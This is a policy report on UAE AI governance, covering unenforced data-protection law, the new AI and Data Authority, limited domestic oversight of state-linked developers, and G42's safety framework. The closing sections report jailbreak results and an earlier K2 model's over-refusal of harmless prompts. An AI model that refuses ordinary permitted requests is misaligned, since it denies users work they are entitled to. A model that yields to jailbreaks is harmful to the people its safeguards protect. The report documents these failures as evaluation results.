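The 2018 law on "Projects of Future Nature" addresses inventors who cannot start work because no rules exist for their invention. The Cabinet can grant an interim licence, or a temporary exemption from federal law, while officials draft permanent rules. The legal publisher Chambers also describes the law as a power to license AI projects in unregulated areas. Neither account mentions a duty to get a licence before training or releasing a model. The Cabinet could presumably make safety tests a condition of a licence, but a developer that breaks no existing rule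 has little reason to apply for one.

### Who falls outside the data protection law

The UAE Government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) took effect on 2 January 2022. Under Article 2 of the official English text, it does not apply to "Government Data" or to "Governmental entities which control or process Personal Data". Article 2 also excludes personal data held by the security and judicial authorities, health and banking data covered by their own laws, and companies in free zones with their own data rules.

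State ownership alone does not exempt a company. Under Article 1, the "establishments" that the law covers include companies wholly or partly owned by the federal government or an emirate's government. The law therefore covers G42 and its subsidiaries unless they are registered in a free zone with its own data law.

TII, which develops Falcon, and MBZUAI, which develops K2, belong to Abu Dhabi's government and are not companies. They are therefore probably "governmental entities", though the law does not define the term. If they are, they have no duties under the law.

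The exemption for government data also makes it less certain that the law binds G42. A ministry might, for example, give a G42 company residents' records and ask it to build a service that predicts who will need help. The ministry is exempt and the company is not, but the records may count as government data, which the law does not define either. G42 could then argue that the law does not apply to the project. The law therefore applies more clearly to data about G42's own staff and private customers than to its work for the state, which is likely to involve the most sensitive records.

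Where the law applies, a company must assess the risks before it uses new technology in ways that seriously threaten people's privacy, but it does the assessment itself and need not publish the result. People can object to automated decisions that harm them, unless they agreed to the automation or another law requires it. They can also ask for a human to review the decision. The law allows companies to process personal data without consent if the person made it public or if the public interest requires it, so it would put only modest limits on training a model with text from the web.

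### Why the law is largely unenforced

Officials left the most important parts of the law for later and never finished them.

1. Regulations. Article 28 gave the Cabinet six months from 20 September 2021 to issue detailed regulations, so they were due by March 2022. They were still missing in June 2026, according to the law firm briefing Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), and none appear to have followed since.
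2. A deadline. Under Article 29, companies have six months to comply, counted from the day the Cabinet issues the regulations. That period has therefore never begun.
3. Penalties. Article 26 leaves it to the Cabinet to list the violations and penalties, after a proposal from the head of the UAE Data Office.
4. A regulator. A separate 2021 decree created the Data Office and gave it the power to investigate, according to Legal Wires. The federal telecoms regulator was to support it for its first two years, as DataGuidance noted. But Morgan Lewis reports that the office never became fully operational, and the government's web page UAE Government's *Data protection laws* still has it in the future tense, as an office that "will act" as the federal data regulator.

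If hackers stole a million people's records from a state-linked company, for example, Article 9 would require the company to tell the Data Office and the people affected by a deadline set in the regulations. Those regulations don't exist, so there is no deadline, and for nearly five years there was no working office to receive the report or impose a fine.

Careful companies probably follow the law anyway, because the Cabinet could issue the regulations at any time. Even a working regulator could ask a company directly only for its register of data processing, and under Article 7 it would need a decision from a judicial authority to demand other information.

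### The two financial free zones

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) each have a data protection commissioner who issues decisions, guidance and sanctions. Morgan Lewis recommends their practice as a model for the rest of the country, which suggests that the federal system's weakness does not come from a national shortage of lawyers or expertise.

DIFC went further on AI in 2023 by amending its data rules to cover autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Companies there must now take precautions when such systems process personal data and tell people clearly how they use that data. DIFC's "AI licence" is a business permit that offers start-ups lower costs and more flexibility, and does not involve approving models.

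These rules bind a state-linked company if it operates in one of the zones. A data protection commissioner could then examine what personal data the company had used to train a model and punish a breach. But the commissioner has no obvious power over a model that helps users make a weapon if it handles personal data properly.

The zones' rules may soon affect more people. A federal decree-law of November 2026 lets firms in the financial free zones serve customers in the rest of the country (Jain, 2026, *UAE eases rules for financial free zones to do business on mainland*). The federal data law exempts companies based on their location, so a free-zone firm would probably remain under its zone's commissioner when serving customers elsewhere in the country. Unless the new decree-law provides otherwise, those customers would gain a working regulator. But DIFC proposed simplifying its data regulations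 in June 2026, Al Bayan reported, so its rules could become lighter as its companies expand.

### What the AI and Data Authority does

The new AI and Data Authority is the body most likely to fix the federal system. It merges the Office of Artificial Intelligence, Digital Economy and Remote Work Applications, the digital government section of the telecoms regulator, and the dormant Data Office. Its chairman, the AI minister Omar Al Olama, ran the Office of Artificial Intelligence before the merger. The Authority reports to the Cabinet, and he is a member of the Cabinet, so he helps supervise his own agency.

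The table divides up the functions in Dubai Media Office's English announcement and adds two that appear only in the longer Arabic version, which Al Bayan published.

| Function | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Unify national priorities for a digital government that uses AI agents | Coordination |
| Align federal and local digital projects | Coordination |
| Propose policies, strategies and legislation | Rule-making |
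| Set standards and guidelines for AI, data and government services | Rule-making |
| Ensure that federal entities comply | Enforcement |
| Write and lead the national AI strategy | Promotion |
| Raise the contribution of AI and the digital economy to GDP | Promotion |
| Help important industries use data in AI applications (Arabic only) | Promotion |
| Build skills through research, development and technical advice | Promotion |
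| Build international partnerships | Promotion |
| Manage government data and its sharing | Operation |
| Develop and run national data platforms that use AI | Operation |
| Oversee the design and delivery of digital government services | Operation |
| Develop federal digital infrastructure (Arabic only) | Operation |
| Support cybersecurity and government information security | Operation |

Only one of the fifteen functions is enforcement. Al Olama also has an economic target to meet, defined as the digital economy's share of GDP in the English announcement and AI's own share in the Arabic one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Unifies AI, Data and Cybersecurity Under New Cabinet-Level Authority* calls the combination a "dual mandate" to speed up adoption and govern it. The Authority also has a third role, running some of the systems itself.

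If one of the Authority's data platforms gave ministries wrong information about thousands of people, the Authority would have to decide whether a platform it built complied with a standard it wrote. Finding a serious fault would also reflect badly on the technology it has to promote. Combining these roles has some merit, since people who run AI systems learn how those systems fail and can write more practical standards, but they are badly placed to judge their own failures.

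### Does the Authority reach TII and G42?

The Authority's announced compliance power covers only federal entities. TII and MBZUAI belong to Abu Dhabi, and G42 and MGX are companies. Under the announced terms, Al Olama cannot order any of them to test a model, hand over results or postpone a release. The founding decree could give the Authority more power than officials announced, but they would probably have mentioned something so important.

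The Authority has inherited the Data Office's work, so it could still affect G42 indirectly by investigating how the company handles personal data, once the Cabinet has issued the regulations and penalties. It could not investigate TII or MBZUAI in this way if they count as government entities. Article 27 of the data law also allows the Cabinet to pass some of the regulator's powers to an emirate's authorities. If it did so for Abu Dhabi, a department of the same government that supports G42 would supervise the company.

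Government purchasing may be a more practical route. If the Authority required federal ministries to buy only AI systems that had passed certain tests, G42's products would have to pass for the company to keep its federal customers. Al Olama could do this under the announced powers, without a new law. However, the tests would not apply to models that TII or IFM releases to the public.

Al Olama could also propose a statute covering all developers. Abu Dhabi's rulers could veto it in the Supreme Council or argue that AI policy in the emirate belongs to their own council, AIATC, whose members include G42's chairman and chief executive.

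### Half the federal government on AI agents

The Authority's first big test is a plan, started by others, for AI agents to take over half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations within two years. The Prime Minister announced it in April 2026. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes systems for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed oversees the plan, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that carries it out.

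Federal entities handled more than 308 million digital transactions through 1,633 services in 2025, according to figures reported by the technology site tbreak. Half of those services would be more than 800.

The government presented its first four AI agents in May. In June the Cabinet gave every federal entity 90 days to choose, design and start building an agent, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. The ten priority areas for the agents include procurement, legislative affairs and internal audit. By September, Middle East AI News reports, officials had begun to extend the project from routine services to policy-making, under the motto "human leads, AI enables", and had cleared it for full implementation.

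Using agents in internal audit calls for particular care. An agent can check far more invoices than a human auditor can, without getting tired or fearing a minister. But if the agents that prepare and audit payments use the same kind of model, they may make the same mistake, and nobody will notice.

Ministers have a strong reason to hurry, because the Prime Minister said in April that he would assess them and directors general on how well and how fast they adopted the technology. The plan provides for a phased introduction and continuous assessment of performance and impact, which should catch some bad agents early. But it mentions no reward for a minister who delays an agent because it makes too many errors. Al Olama, who heads the standards body, is also a minister, so the Prime Minister will presumably judge him partly on the speed of adoption, which the body's standards might slow down.

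The data protection law exempts the ministries, so it offers little protection against decisions made by government AI. If a private employer's software rejects someone, that person has a right to ask for human review, even if no regulator enforces it. The law gives no such right to someone refused a permit by a federal AI agent, though other laws may allow an appeal.

In April the Cabinet also approved a policy under which the government collects data once and shares it among federal bodies, local bodies and the private sector. The policy includes privacy and security safeguards, but the Cabinet can change a policy much more easily than a statute.

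### What the government has issued since June 2026

Since founding the Authority, the government has done much more to spread AI than to regulate it. At a Cabinet meeting on 25 November, Sheikh Mohammed presented FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026). The Cabinet also approved the country's first government strategy for agentic AI. Days later, 17 companies and other partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, joined the platform (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026).

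FedAI could make agents safer because one platform can have common access controls, records and security, while fifty separate systems would be hard to supervise. But a flaw in the platform could spread through the whole federal government. Its safety depends much on who tests it, and the announcements do not name an outside tester.

The free-zone decree-law followed at the end of November. According to TradeArabia's *UAE issues new decree on financial free zones* (2026), it is meant to bring the zones and the rest of the country closer together and to attract financial companies. The Authority does not appear to have issued any binding standard for AI developers in its first six months. That is a short time for a new agency, but the Cabinet acted on a strategy and a national platform in the same months, and the data regulations are more than four years late.

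### The case for light rules

Officials present fast adoption as a benefit to the public. When Sheikh Mohammed founded the Authority, he promised a government "built around people, not paperwork". Law firms argue that if officials wrote detailed rules before they understood a technology, they would probably ban useful things and miss the real dangers. Latham & Watkins point out that the 2018 law lets trials go ahead while officials prepare suitable rules. Morgan Lewis praise the country for "pairing ambition with pragmatism", and see no conflict between good regulation and commercial growth.

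There is some evidence that the UAE's approach helps governments adopt AI. Albous and Anouze surveyed 203 middle-ranking and senior government employees in the Gulf and found that technical infrastructure and clear orders from the top had the strongest influence on successful AI projects. The survey measured whether governments managed to put AI to use, but not whether the AI harmed anyone.

Law firms have clients who prefer few rules, yet Morgan Lewis criticises the missing data regulations as an uncertainty that has "far outstayed its welcome". Albous and Anouze likewise warn that unclear liability can discourage private firms from taking part. A short, finished law would serve these firms better than a long one that lacks its regulations. The case for light rules therefore does not justify the current data protection law, which is as demanding on paper as many European laws but gives people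 little protection in practice.

The case against heavy rules is also weaker for large models than for ordinary software. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would exempt almost every start-up in the country, which would largely answer the strongest objection, that heavy rules overwhelm small companies that cannot afford compliance departments. The rule would cover G42, IFM, perhaps TII and very few others, and the government already funds or partly owns all three.

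## Who inside the UAE could check these bodies?

No domestic body fully meets the definition of independent scrutiny. Abu Dhabi's state auditor comes closest, because it can enter most state-linked developers without warning and copy their files. But it answers to the Ruler and has no duty to publish what it finds, and its chairman joined AIATC in October 2025. Journalists, campaigners and academics see much less and can go to prison for embarrassing the state. When Emirati technology companies faced serious accusations in 2019, nearly all the evidence came from abroad.

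| Possible check | Separate appointment | Access | Freedom to publish | Power to stop or penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi's auditor | No, the Ruler appoints its chairman | Very wide | Only if its chairman agrees | Yes, but it needs the Ruler's approval to act against senior people |
| Federal auditor | Doubtful, the President appoints its chairman | Very wide, but only for federal bodies | Only if its chairman agrees | Yes, with similar limits |
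| Courts | No | Only what a case brings out | Partly | Yes |
| Federal National Council | Partly | Weak | Partly | No |
| Main local media | No | Weak | No | No |
| Campaign groups | Doubtful, they need a government licence | Weak | No | No |
| University researchers | Not at state universities | Good for published models | Mostly on technical subjects | No |
| Company whistleblowers | No | Good | No, they can safely tell only the auditor | No |

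### The state auditors

Humaid Abushibs heads two state audit bodies. He has chaired the Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority since March 2020 and has been President of the UAE Accountability Authority, the federal auditor, since December 2022, according to *HE Humaid Obaid Abushibs*, a profile from IAACA, an international association of anti-corruption agencies. The Abu Dhabi post matters more here because most of the AI developers and funds belong to that emirate.

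A 2023 law in the Abu Dhabi Government's gazette lets the emirate's auditor examine councils, universities, institutes, funds, and any company in which state bodies hold more than 25%, directly or through other companies. Until 2020 the threshold was 50%, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority strengthens safeguarding of public funds* (2021). ATRC, TII, MBZUAI, Mubadala and AIATC clearly fall under the law. MGX probably does too, since Mubadala is a founding partner. G42 is less certain because the size of the state's stake is not public, but the Ruler can add any company that has a smaller state stake or receives state money.

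Suppose the auditors suspected that AIATC had steered a contract to G42 because four of its members are G42 directors. The law explicitly allows them to investigate this kind of conflict of interest. They could enter both offices without permission, copy any document, inspect the computer systems and summon G42's managers. But they would need the Ruler's approval to summon a senior government official or to suspend a company's chairman. If G42 disputed the findings, the Ruler would decide who was right. An inquiry into Sheikh Tahnoon would therefore depend at several points on the consent of the Ruler, his brother.

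The auditors examine accounts, purchasing, efficiency, legal compliance and information security. They could find out if TII had paid for safety tests that never took place. They are not specifically tasked with testing whether a model is dangerous, although they may hire outside experts. No known rule requires a developer to test for dangerous abilities, so one that skipped the tests would not have broken a rule the auditors could enforce.

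The chairman reports to the Ruler, and the law does not require him to publish any audit. An employee who leaks a document faces one to five years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million dirhams (about $545,000), or both. The chairman can authorise disclosure in writing. Many years ago the office published criticism in its annual report, which announced 700 recommendations for improving companies' audits and data, 142 of which needed immediate attention, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi Accountability Authority calls out state-owned firms*.

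The federal auditor has similar powers over ministries and federal agencies, so it could examine the AI and Data Authority and the AI agents that ministries are building. Under its law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Law by Decree No. (56) of 2023* (2023), the head of the Presidential Court agrees the auditor's draft budget, handles its disputes with the bodies it audits, and can propose that the President or Prime Minister exempt a body from audit. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed holds that post and also oversees the plan to move half of the federal government onto AI agents. He would therefore handle the dispute if the auditor criticised one of those agents and the ministry objected.

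The auditors are independent of the managers they examine, but not of Sheikh Mohamed. Officials describe them as independent, and ARABOSAI's *UAE Accountability Authority*, a profile from the association of Arab state auditors, says the original 1976 law ensured the federal body's full independence from the executive. Managers cannot give the auditors orders, and an auditor who leaves normally has to wait two years before working for a body he or she has audited. However, Sheikh Mohamed, as Ruler and as President, appoints both chairmen, approves both budgets and receives both sets of reports, and he can dismiss the federal chairman by decree.

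### What the council seat changes

Under Abu Dhabi law, the chairman of the emirate's audit body needs the Ruler's approval for any other public job, and may join a committee that reports to the government only if his terms of service allow it. The Ruler himself appointed Abushibs to AIATC, so the appointment is presumably legal.

Abushibs's dual role still weakens the audit. AIATC draws up funding and investment programmes that his staff may later have to examine. If a programme lost billions, they would be judging a decision their own chairman had helped make. State auditors elsewhere try to avoid this. The Mexico Declaration, adopted in 2007 by their international organisation, INTOSAI, says they should stay out of the management of the bodies they audit.

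An auditor who attends the council's meetings can object before money is spent and learn which projects deserve a closer look. But he could do both as an observer, without sharing responsibility for the council's decisions. There is no evidence that Abushibs has softened an audit of an AI body, though outsiders would be unlikely to find out if he had.

### Company whistleblowers

Both audit laws protect people who report financial or administrative corruption to the auditor. Such a report does not breach a confidentiality agreement, anyone who harms an informant for reporting can go to prison for up to a year, and the auditor may pay a reward. On paper, an accountant at MBZUAI who discovered a fraudulent contract could report it to the auditor reasonably safely.

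An engineer at TII who found that an unreleased Falcon model gave good instructions for making a chemical weapon would be in a much weaker position. That danger would not obviously count as corruption, which in Abu Dhabi's law mostly means acts like misusing funds or abusing an office. The federal law also counts negligence that harms the interests of the state, but TII is not a federal body.

If the engineer went to a journalist instead, the audit law would offer no protection. It might be used against the engineer, since the auditor can investigate leaks of official information and any statement that harms the emirate's economic interests. Many AI engineers in the UAE are foreigners, and their right to live there usually depends on their jobs.

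### Courts and the Federal National Council

Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 0 out of 4 for judicial independence and notes that all judicial authority ultimately rests with the seven rulers. The problem is worse in security cases. In its study of the UAE and three other Arab countries, MENA Rights Group, a legal advocacy organisation, describes courts without guarantees of impartiality, long detention without outside contact, and little or no access to lawyers.

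Commercial courts are more promising. Abu Dhabi's financial free zone has its own courts, which apply English common law and employ experienced foreign judges. If a foreign customer sued G42 there over a faulty AI system, the case could make internal documents public. But companies often send such disputes to private arbitration, and a judge could enforce only the contract, since no law imposes a safety duty. Someone harmed by a model who had no contract would find it even harder to bring a case.

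The Federal National Council could ask Omar Al Olama, the federal AI minister, about the agents in federal ministries, provided the Cabinet did not object. It has no comparable power over ATRC or G42. It also cannot freely question the auditor, although the auditor may audit the council. The council's president needs the UAE President's approval even to invite the auditor to a session about his own reports.

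### The press and civil society

The Paris-based press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) ranked the UAE 158th of 180 countries in its 2026 index, with a score of 30.86 out of 100. The UAE rose six places from 2025, according to State Media Monitor's *UAE* (2026), but remained in RSF's lowest category, "very serious". The index's five indicators are politics, economics, law, society and safety, according to GIJN (2026), a network of investigative journalists. RSF calculates them from a count of abuses and a questionnaire for press specialists.

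Small movements in the ranking mean little. RSF partly blamed an economic decline for the UAE's fall in 2025, and it found that repression increased in 2026 even though the country's ranking improved.

For Freedom House's main index, analysts instead answer 25 questions worth up to four points each. In 2026 the UAE scored 18 out of 100, with zeros for free media, government openness and the freedom of non-governmental organisations. It got 2 out of 4 for safeguards against corruption, which fits the impression that the auditors are the strongest domestic check. Freedom House gave the country 28 out of 100 for internet freedom in 2025. Both organisations campaign for the freedoms they measure, and their scores depend on judgement. Media ownership and the text of the laws are easier to verify.

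State Media Monitor examined seven main media organisations and found all of them under state control or close to it. Sky News Arabia was a partial exception until 2026, when its British partner gave up its stake and left a company controlled by the ruling family in charge. Since January 2026 one federal body, the National Media Authority, has licensed and monitored the media and run the state news agency.

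Media ownership affects what the public learns about AI. Al Bayan, which carried the state news agency's report of AIATC's October 2026 meeting, belongs to Dubai's government media group. The National, which covers MGX and G42 in detail, belongs to International Media Investments, a company linked to Sheikh Mansour. These outlets are useful for appointments, dates and official plans, but they are unlikely to investigate the people who made the plans. Dina's question about whether Abu Dhabi had really "deployed" $100 billion of AI capital suggests that the regional business press has a little more freedom to question official claims.

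The law makes it risky to question these bodies publicly. Federal Decree-Law No. 34 of 2021, on rumours and cybercrime, punishes anyone who spreads false news online that contradicts official sources. The minimum sentence is a year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams. Both minimums double during a crisis or if the story turns public opinion against a state authority. The law also punishes publishing information to damage the reputation of the state or its institutions. If a reporter wrote that MBZUAI had hidden a bad test result and the source then withdrew the claim, the reporter could fall under both provisions.

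In 2026 the authorities showed how widely they could use such laws. After Iranian missiles struck the country, the attorney-general banned images of the strikes and information about them, according to RSF's *Censored war*. Prosecutors charged about 20 people, including a British tourist, according to JournalismPakistan's *UAE charges 20 over videos of Iranian missile strikes* (2026). Women Journalists Without Chains, a campaign group, counted at least 109 detentions in Abu Dhabi between 10 and 26 March. Its figure is hard to verify, but Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1000 for online war posts* describes similar arrests across the region.

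Governments at war have a good reason to restrict images that can help an enemy correct its aim. But the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war risk becoming permanent* (2026) found Gulf states punishing routine reporting of events in plain view, and warned that emergency restrictions often outlast the emergency. Inès Osman of MENA Rights Group told Index on Censorship (*The Gulf's war on information*, 2026) that the laws were old, but that the authorities now applied them to ordinary people who had not thought of their posts as political. Under the attorney-general's ban, a resident who filmed a missile hitting an AI data centre could not safely post the video.

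The government says speech is free within the law, as the constitution guarantees, and treats the best-known prisoners as security offenders. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld 15-year sentences for five people, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, whom prosecutors had accused of using online posts to support a terrorist organisation. Freedom House calls the five human rights defenders and says their mass trial lacked due process. Mansoor is the kind of person who might now be asking how the police use AI, but he has been in detention since 2017.

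### University researchers

Academics have the best technical access outside the companies. A paper from an Emirati university other than MBZUAI showing that one of K2 Horizon's scores was inflated would probably cause no trouble, because researchers routinely criticise each other's models and IFM invites them to inspect its work. Researchers at MBZUAI may know more, but they would be criticising their own employer.

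Researchers face more risk when they study the people who use AI models than when they study the models themselves. Nasser bin Ghaith, an Emirati economist, is among the five whose sentences the court upheld, and he has been in detention since 2015. In 2018 a court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student who had researched the country's security policy, to life in prison for spying. The President pardoned him five days later. Emirati officials maintained that he was a British intelligence officer, which Britain denied. After such cases, an academic in Abu Dhabi would have good reason to study Falcon's errors in Arabic rather than police surveillance. Freedom House gives the country 1 out of 4 for academic freedom.

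### DarkMatter

Faisal Al Bannai, who now runs ATRC, founded DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity company that did much of its work for the government. In January 2019 Reuters reported that former American intelligence staff had worked at DarkMatter on Project Raven, a secret hacking operation that an American contractor had run before 2016. The operation's targets included foreign governments, journalists, activists including Mansoor, and some Americans.

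Reuters' main named source was Lori Stroud, a former US National Security Agency analyst who had worked on the project. She said that when she questioned the targeting of Americans, her managers put her on leave and took her passport, and she could not leave the country for two months. She spoke publicly only after returning to the United States.

Al Bannai had told the Associated Press in 2018 that DarkMatter did not do any hacking. After the Reuters report, Anwar Gargash, then a minister of state for foreign affairs, said the UAE had a "cyber capability" and needed to protect itself, but denied that it targeted Americans or friendly countries.

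American prosecutors later confirmed important parts of the story. In September 2021 the US Justice Department announced agreements with three former American intelligence or military employees, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke. They admitted breaking American laws on hacking and on the export of military services, and agreed to pay about $1.7 million. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. The court papers did not name their Emirati employer, but press reports identified it as DarkMatter. Freedom House says the case involved hacking software supplied to the Emirati government and used against perceived opponents. The prosecutors did not charge DarkMatter or Al Bannai, and the agreements do not show what he personally knew.

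### ToTok

ToTok, a free messaging app unrelated to TikTok, spread quickly in 2019 because it allowed calls, which the UAE blocks on WhatsApp and similar services. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that Emirati intelligence was using ToTok to follow users' conversations, movements and contacts. The newspaper relied on American officials familiar with a classified assessment and on its own investigation, which linked the app's developer to DarkMatter.

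The Associated Press then linked ToTok to G42. Company records in Abu Dhabi listed G42 as ToTok's sole shareholder, and G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, had previously run a DarkMatter subsidiary. ToTok denied spying. Its co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, told the AP that he knew of no links between the project and Emirati intelligence. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores.

The allegation that ToTok was a spying tool has less public proof than the DarkMatter case. Nobody has published the American assessment, and no court has examined the claim. Patrick Wardle, an American security researcher who analysed the app, found no hidden malicious code. ToTok asked for access to contacts, location and the microphone, as many messaging apps do, and users agreed. Whether it was a spying tool depended on who could read the data on its servers, which nobody could determine by analysing the app.

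### What these cases can show about AI models

In both cases the most important information came from outside the UAE: from a former employee who had gone home, American officials, foreign reporters and foreign prosecutors. The main exception was G42's shareholding, which came from Abu Dhabi's company records. No Emirati auditor, court or newspaper is known to have published an investigation of either company. Auditors do not have to publish their findings, so an internal inquiry may have taken place without the public knowing.

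The cases are also relevant because Al Bannai and Peng Xiao, who were involved in them, now sit on AIATC. They may have learned from the damage to their reputations, and G42 now has American directors and partners with a lot to lose. But neither man's career in the UAE visibly suffered, so the accusations gave their colleagues little reason to fear domestic scrutiny.

None of this is evidence that Falcon or K2 is used to spy on anyone. A model that a researcher downloads and runs on a disconnected computer cannot send data to Abu Dhabi. ToTok is more comparable to AI services that G42 or a ministry runs on its own servers, where users type in questions, health problems and business plans. Such a service could work as advertised while someone else read what users had written. Testing the model would not reveal this, so an examiner would need the server logs. The state auditor has the clearest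 legal power of any domestic body to demand them.

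## Has anyone independent tested the models or reviewed the safety promises?

Outside researchers have tested the Emirati models' capabilities and found at least one exaggeration, but they have done much less to test whether the models are dangerous. G42 has published a safety framework and promised annual external audits, but its first report on the subject names no auditor and gives no test results. The framework also doesn't cover K2 Horizon, the country's most capable model, because a university makes it.

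### What G42 and TII signed in Seoul

G42 and TII both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK Government, a co-host, announced 16 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu. The commitments are voluntary, and nobody can fine a company for breaking them. Signatories undertook to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, during training
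- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not
- give named people inside the organisation responsibility for all this
- tell the public how they were doing it, including what part outsiders played

They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025, according to the archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

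G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before that summit. TII appears to have missed the deadline. Ten months later, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, listed twelve developers with published policies, and TII was not among them. Five more of the original 16 signatories, including IBM and Mistral, are also missing from the list, so TII is not unusual.

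The lapse matters less than it would have in 2023, when Falcon 180B was near the frontier, because the commitments concern frontier models and TII now makes small ones. But TII did not make its promise of a framework conditional on building frontier models. It could have kept the promise with a short document stating the model size or capability at which it would start testing for severe risks.

### G42's framework step by step

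METR and SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, helped G42 to write its framework. According to the summary on G42's website, it works like this:

1. Look for dangerous abilities. G42 evaluates each model throughout its life for the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon or automate cyberattacks. The summary mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation only as possible later additions, although G42's press release already included autonomous decision-making.
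2. Compare the results with thresholds. A "frontier capability threshold" is the point at which an ability becomes risky enough to need stronger protection.
3. Choose the protections. One set of four levels guards against misuse of a deployed model, and another guards against theft of its weights.
4. Decide. A governance board inside G42 oversees compliance, investigates breaches and responds to incidents.
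5. Report and audit. G42 publishes a yearly transparency report and brings in outside reviewers once a year.

| Level | Protection against misuse | Protection against theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic safeguards | No significant security risk, so G42 may release the model openly |
| 2 | Live monitoring, filtering of prompts, detection of unusual behaviour | Access controls, simulated attacks |
| 3 | Adversarial testing by experts, release in phases | Encryption, approval by several people for access |
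| 4 | Maximum protocols for high-stakes models | Maximum security |

If G42 trained a model that could break into company networks with little human help, it would raise the model's level on both scales, and its staff might then monitor conversations and block suspicious prompts. These measures work only while the model stays on servers that G42 or a trusted partner controls. G42 cannot filter prompts once outsiders have downloaded the model, which is presumably why the summary mentions open release only at the lowest security level.

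The people who make these decisions all work for G42. Its chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson, led the first governance board, and the other members also worked for the company, according to Cabral in *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches AI safety framework*. G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a longer chain of committees in place by October 2025. The executive council at the top "derives its authority from the CEO", Peng Xiao. Lower down, a review committee can halt a project that poses unacceptable risks. G42 calls this committee independent because it has no conflict of interest with any team in the group. That should help it resist pressure from product managers, but it is still part of the company it reviews.

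The framework also allows exceptions. A business leader at G42 who expects to break the responsible AI policy can ask for one under the company's general risk procedures. Most large companies have something similar. Exceptions to the biological and cyber thresholds would be more worrying, and the transparency report does not rule them out.

### What G42 has reported so far

The transparency report came out eight months after the framework and two months after G42's own deadline for having the governance structures in place. The executive council had its terms of reference and was "ready to actively engage", which suggests it had not yet done much. One of the report's few figures on G42's own compliance is the 92% of full-time employees who had completed basic AI training. The report gives no result for any model on the biological or cyber thresholds.

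G42 admits that much of the work is unfinished. It says that its tools are harder to apply across languages and cultures, and that it is still adding safety information to its model cards. Another company runs an anonymous hotline for G42, through which employees and partners can report concerns about AI. The hotline is an improvement for a worried engineer, but G42 still decides what to do about the report.

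The promised external audits are "governance audits", which check whether the company followed its procedures, such as holding committee meetings, keeping records and signing forms. That is useful, but an auditor could approve every form without testing whether the model helps people make a pathogen. G42 would presumably also choose and pay the auditor. If so, the audits would fail the test that someone other than the company appoints the auditor, as ordinary company audits do. A published audit would still be much better than none.

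G42 writes that oversight lies with the "UAE Ministry of AI", but the federal AI minister has no announced power over G42's models.

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents kill people. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. All the frameworks, including G42's, scored badly, with results from 8% to 35%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so it was partly grading its own work, though the low scores suggest that it was not very lenient. SaferAI graded the companies' written promises, which is easier than checking whether they kept them.

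### Why the promises miss K2 Horizon

MBZUAI did not sign the Seoul commitments and is not on METR's list of developers with safety policies. IFM did not exist at the time of the summit; MBZUAI set it up in May 2025. G42's framework applies to G42's models. It arguably should have applied to K2 Think, which G42 and MBZUAI released together in September 2025, but the transparency report published a month later does not mention K2 Think. G42 did not co-develop K2 Horizon, which IFM made.

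So IFM, the Abu Dhabi body that now builds the strongest model, is not one of the two that made safety promises. This is probably an accident of timing and would be easy to fix. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs the university's trustees and sits on G42's board, could propose that IFM adopt G42's framework. IFM would then have to establish, before each open release, that the model belonged at the lowest security level.

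### What the developers tested themselves

IFM published detailed safety results for its earlier models. In late 2025 it tested K2-V2, the base for its later reasoning model, on 14,700 prompts from 72 datasets, and the model responded as intended to 86.4% of them. Its answers on chemistry and biology were safe more than 97% of the time. More than half of the datasets with low scores involved jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The model was also far too cautious with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a Python program, and scored 11% on one set of them.

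MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) reports that the next model had overcome this excessive caution. The model behaved safely on about 98% of tests about violence, hate, crime and medicine. It scored only 83% on tests of privacy and physical safety, where IFM labelled the risk "Critical", and it refused 89.5% of requests to write software exploits. IFM deserves credit for publishing these figures when it released the model, but a "Critical" rating that does not delay a release has little practical meaning. G42's framework has faults, but it does tie test results to decisions.

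Safety was much less prominent when K2 Horizon came out. MBZUAI's launch statement mentions no safety tests, and IFM's model cards for the flagship and the 7-billion-parameter model cover only capability. IFM may well have rerun the safety tests it used on K2 Think V2. The older results are weak evidence about the new models because K2 Horizon, unlike K2 Think V2, is tuned to use software tools. The flagship completes 70% of the command-line tasks on Terminal-Bench, so it might be able to carry out parts of a cyberattack as well as describe them.

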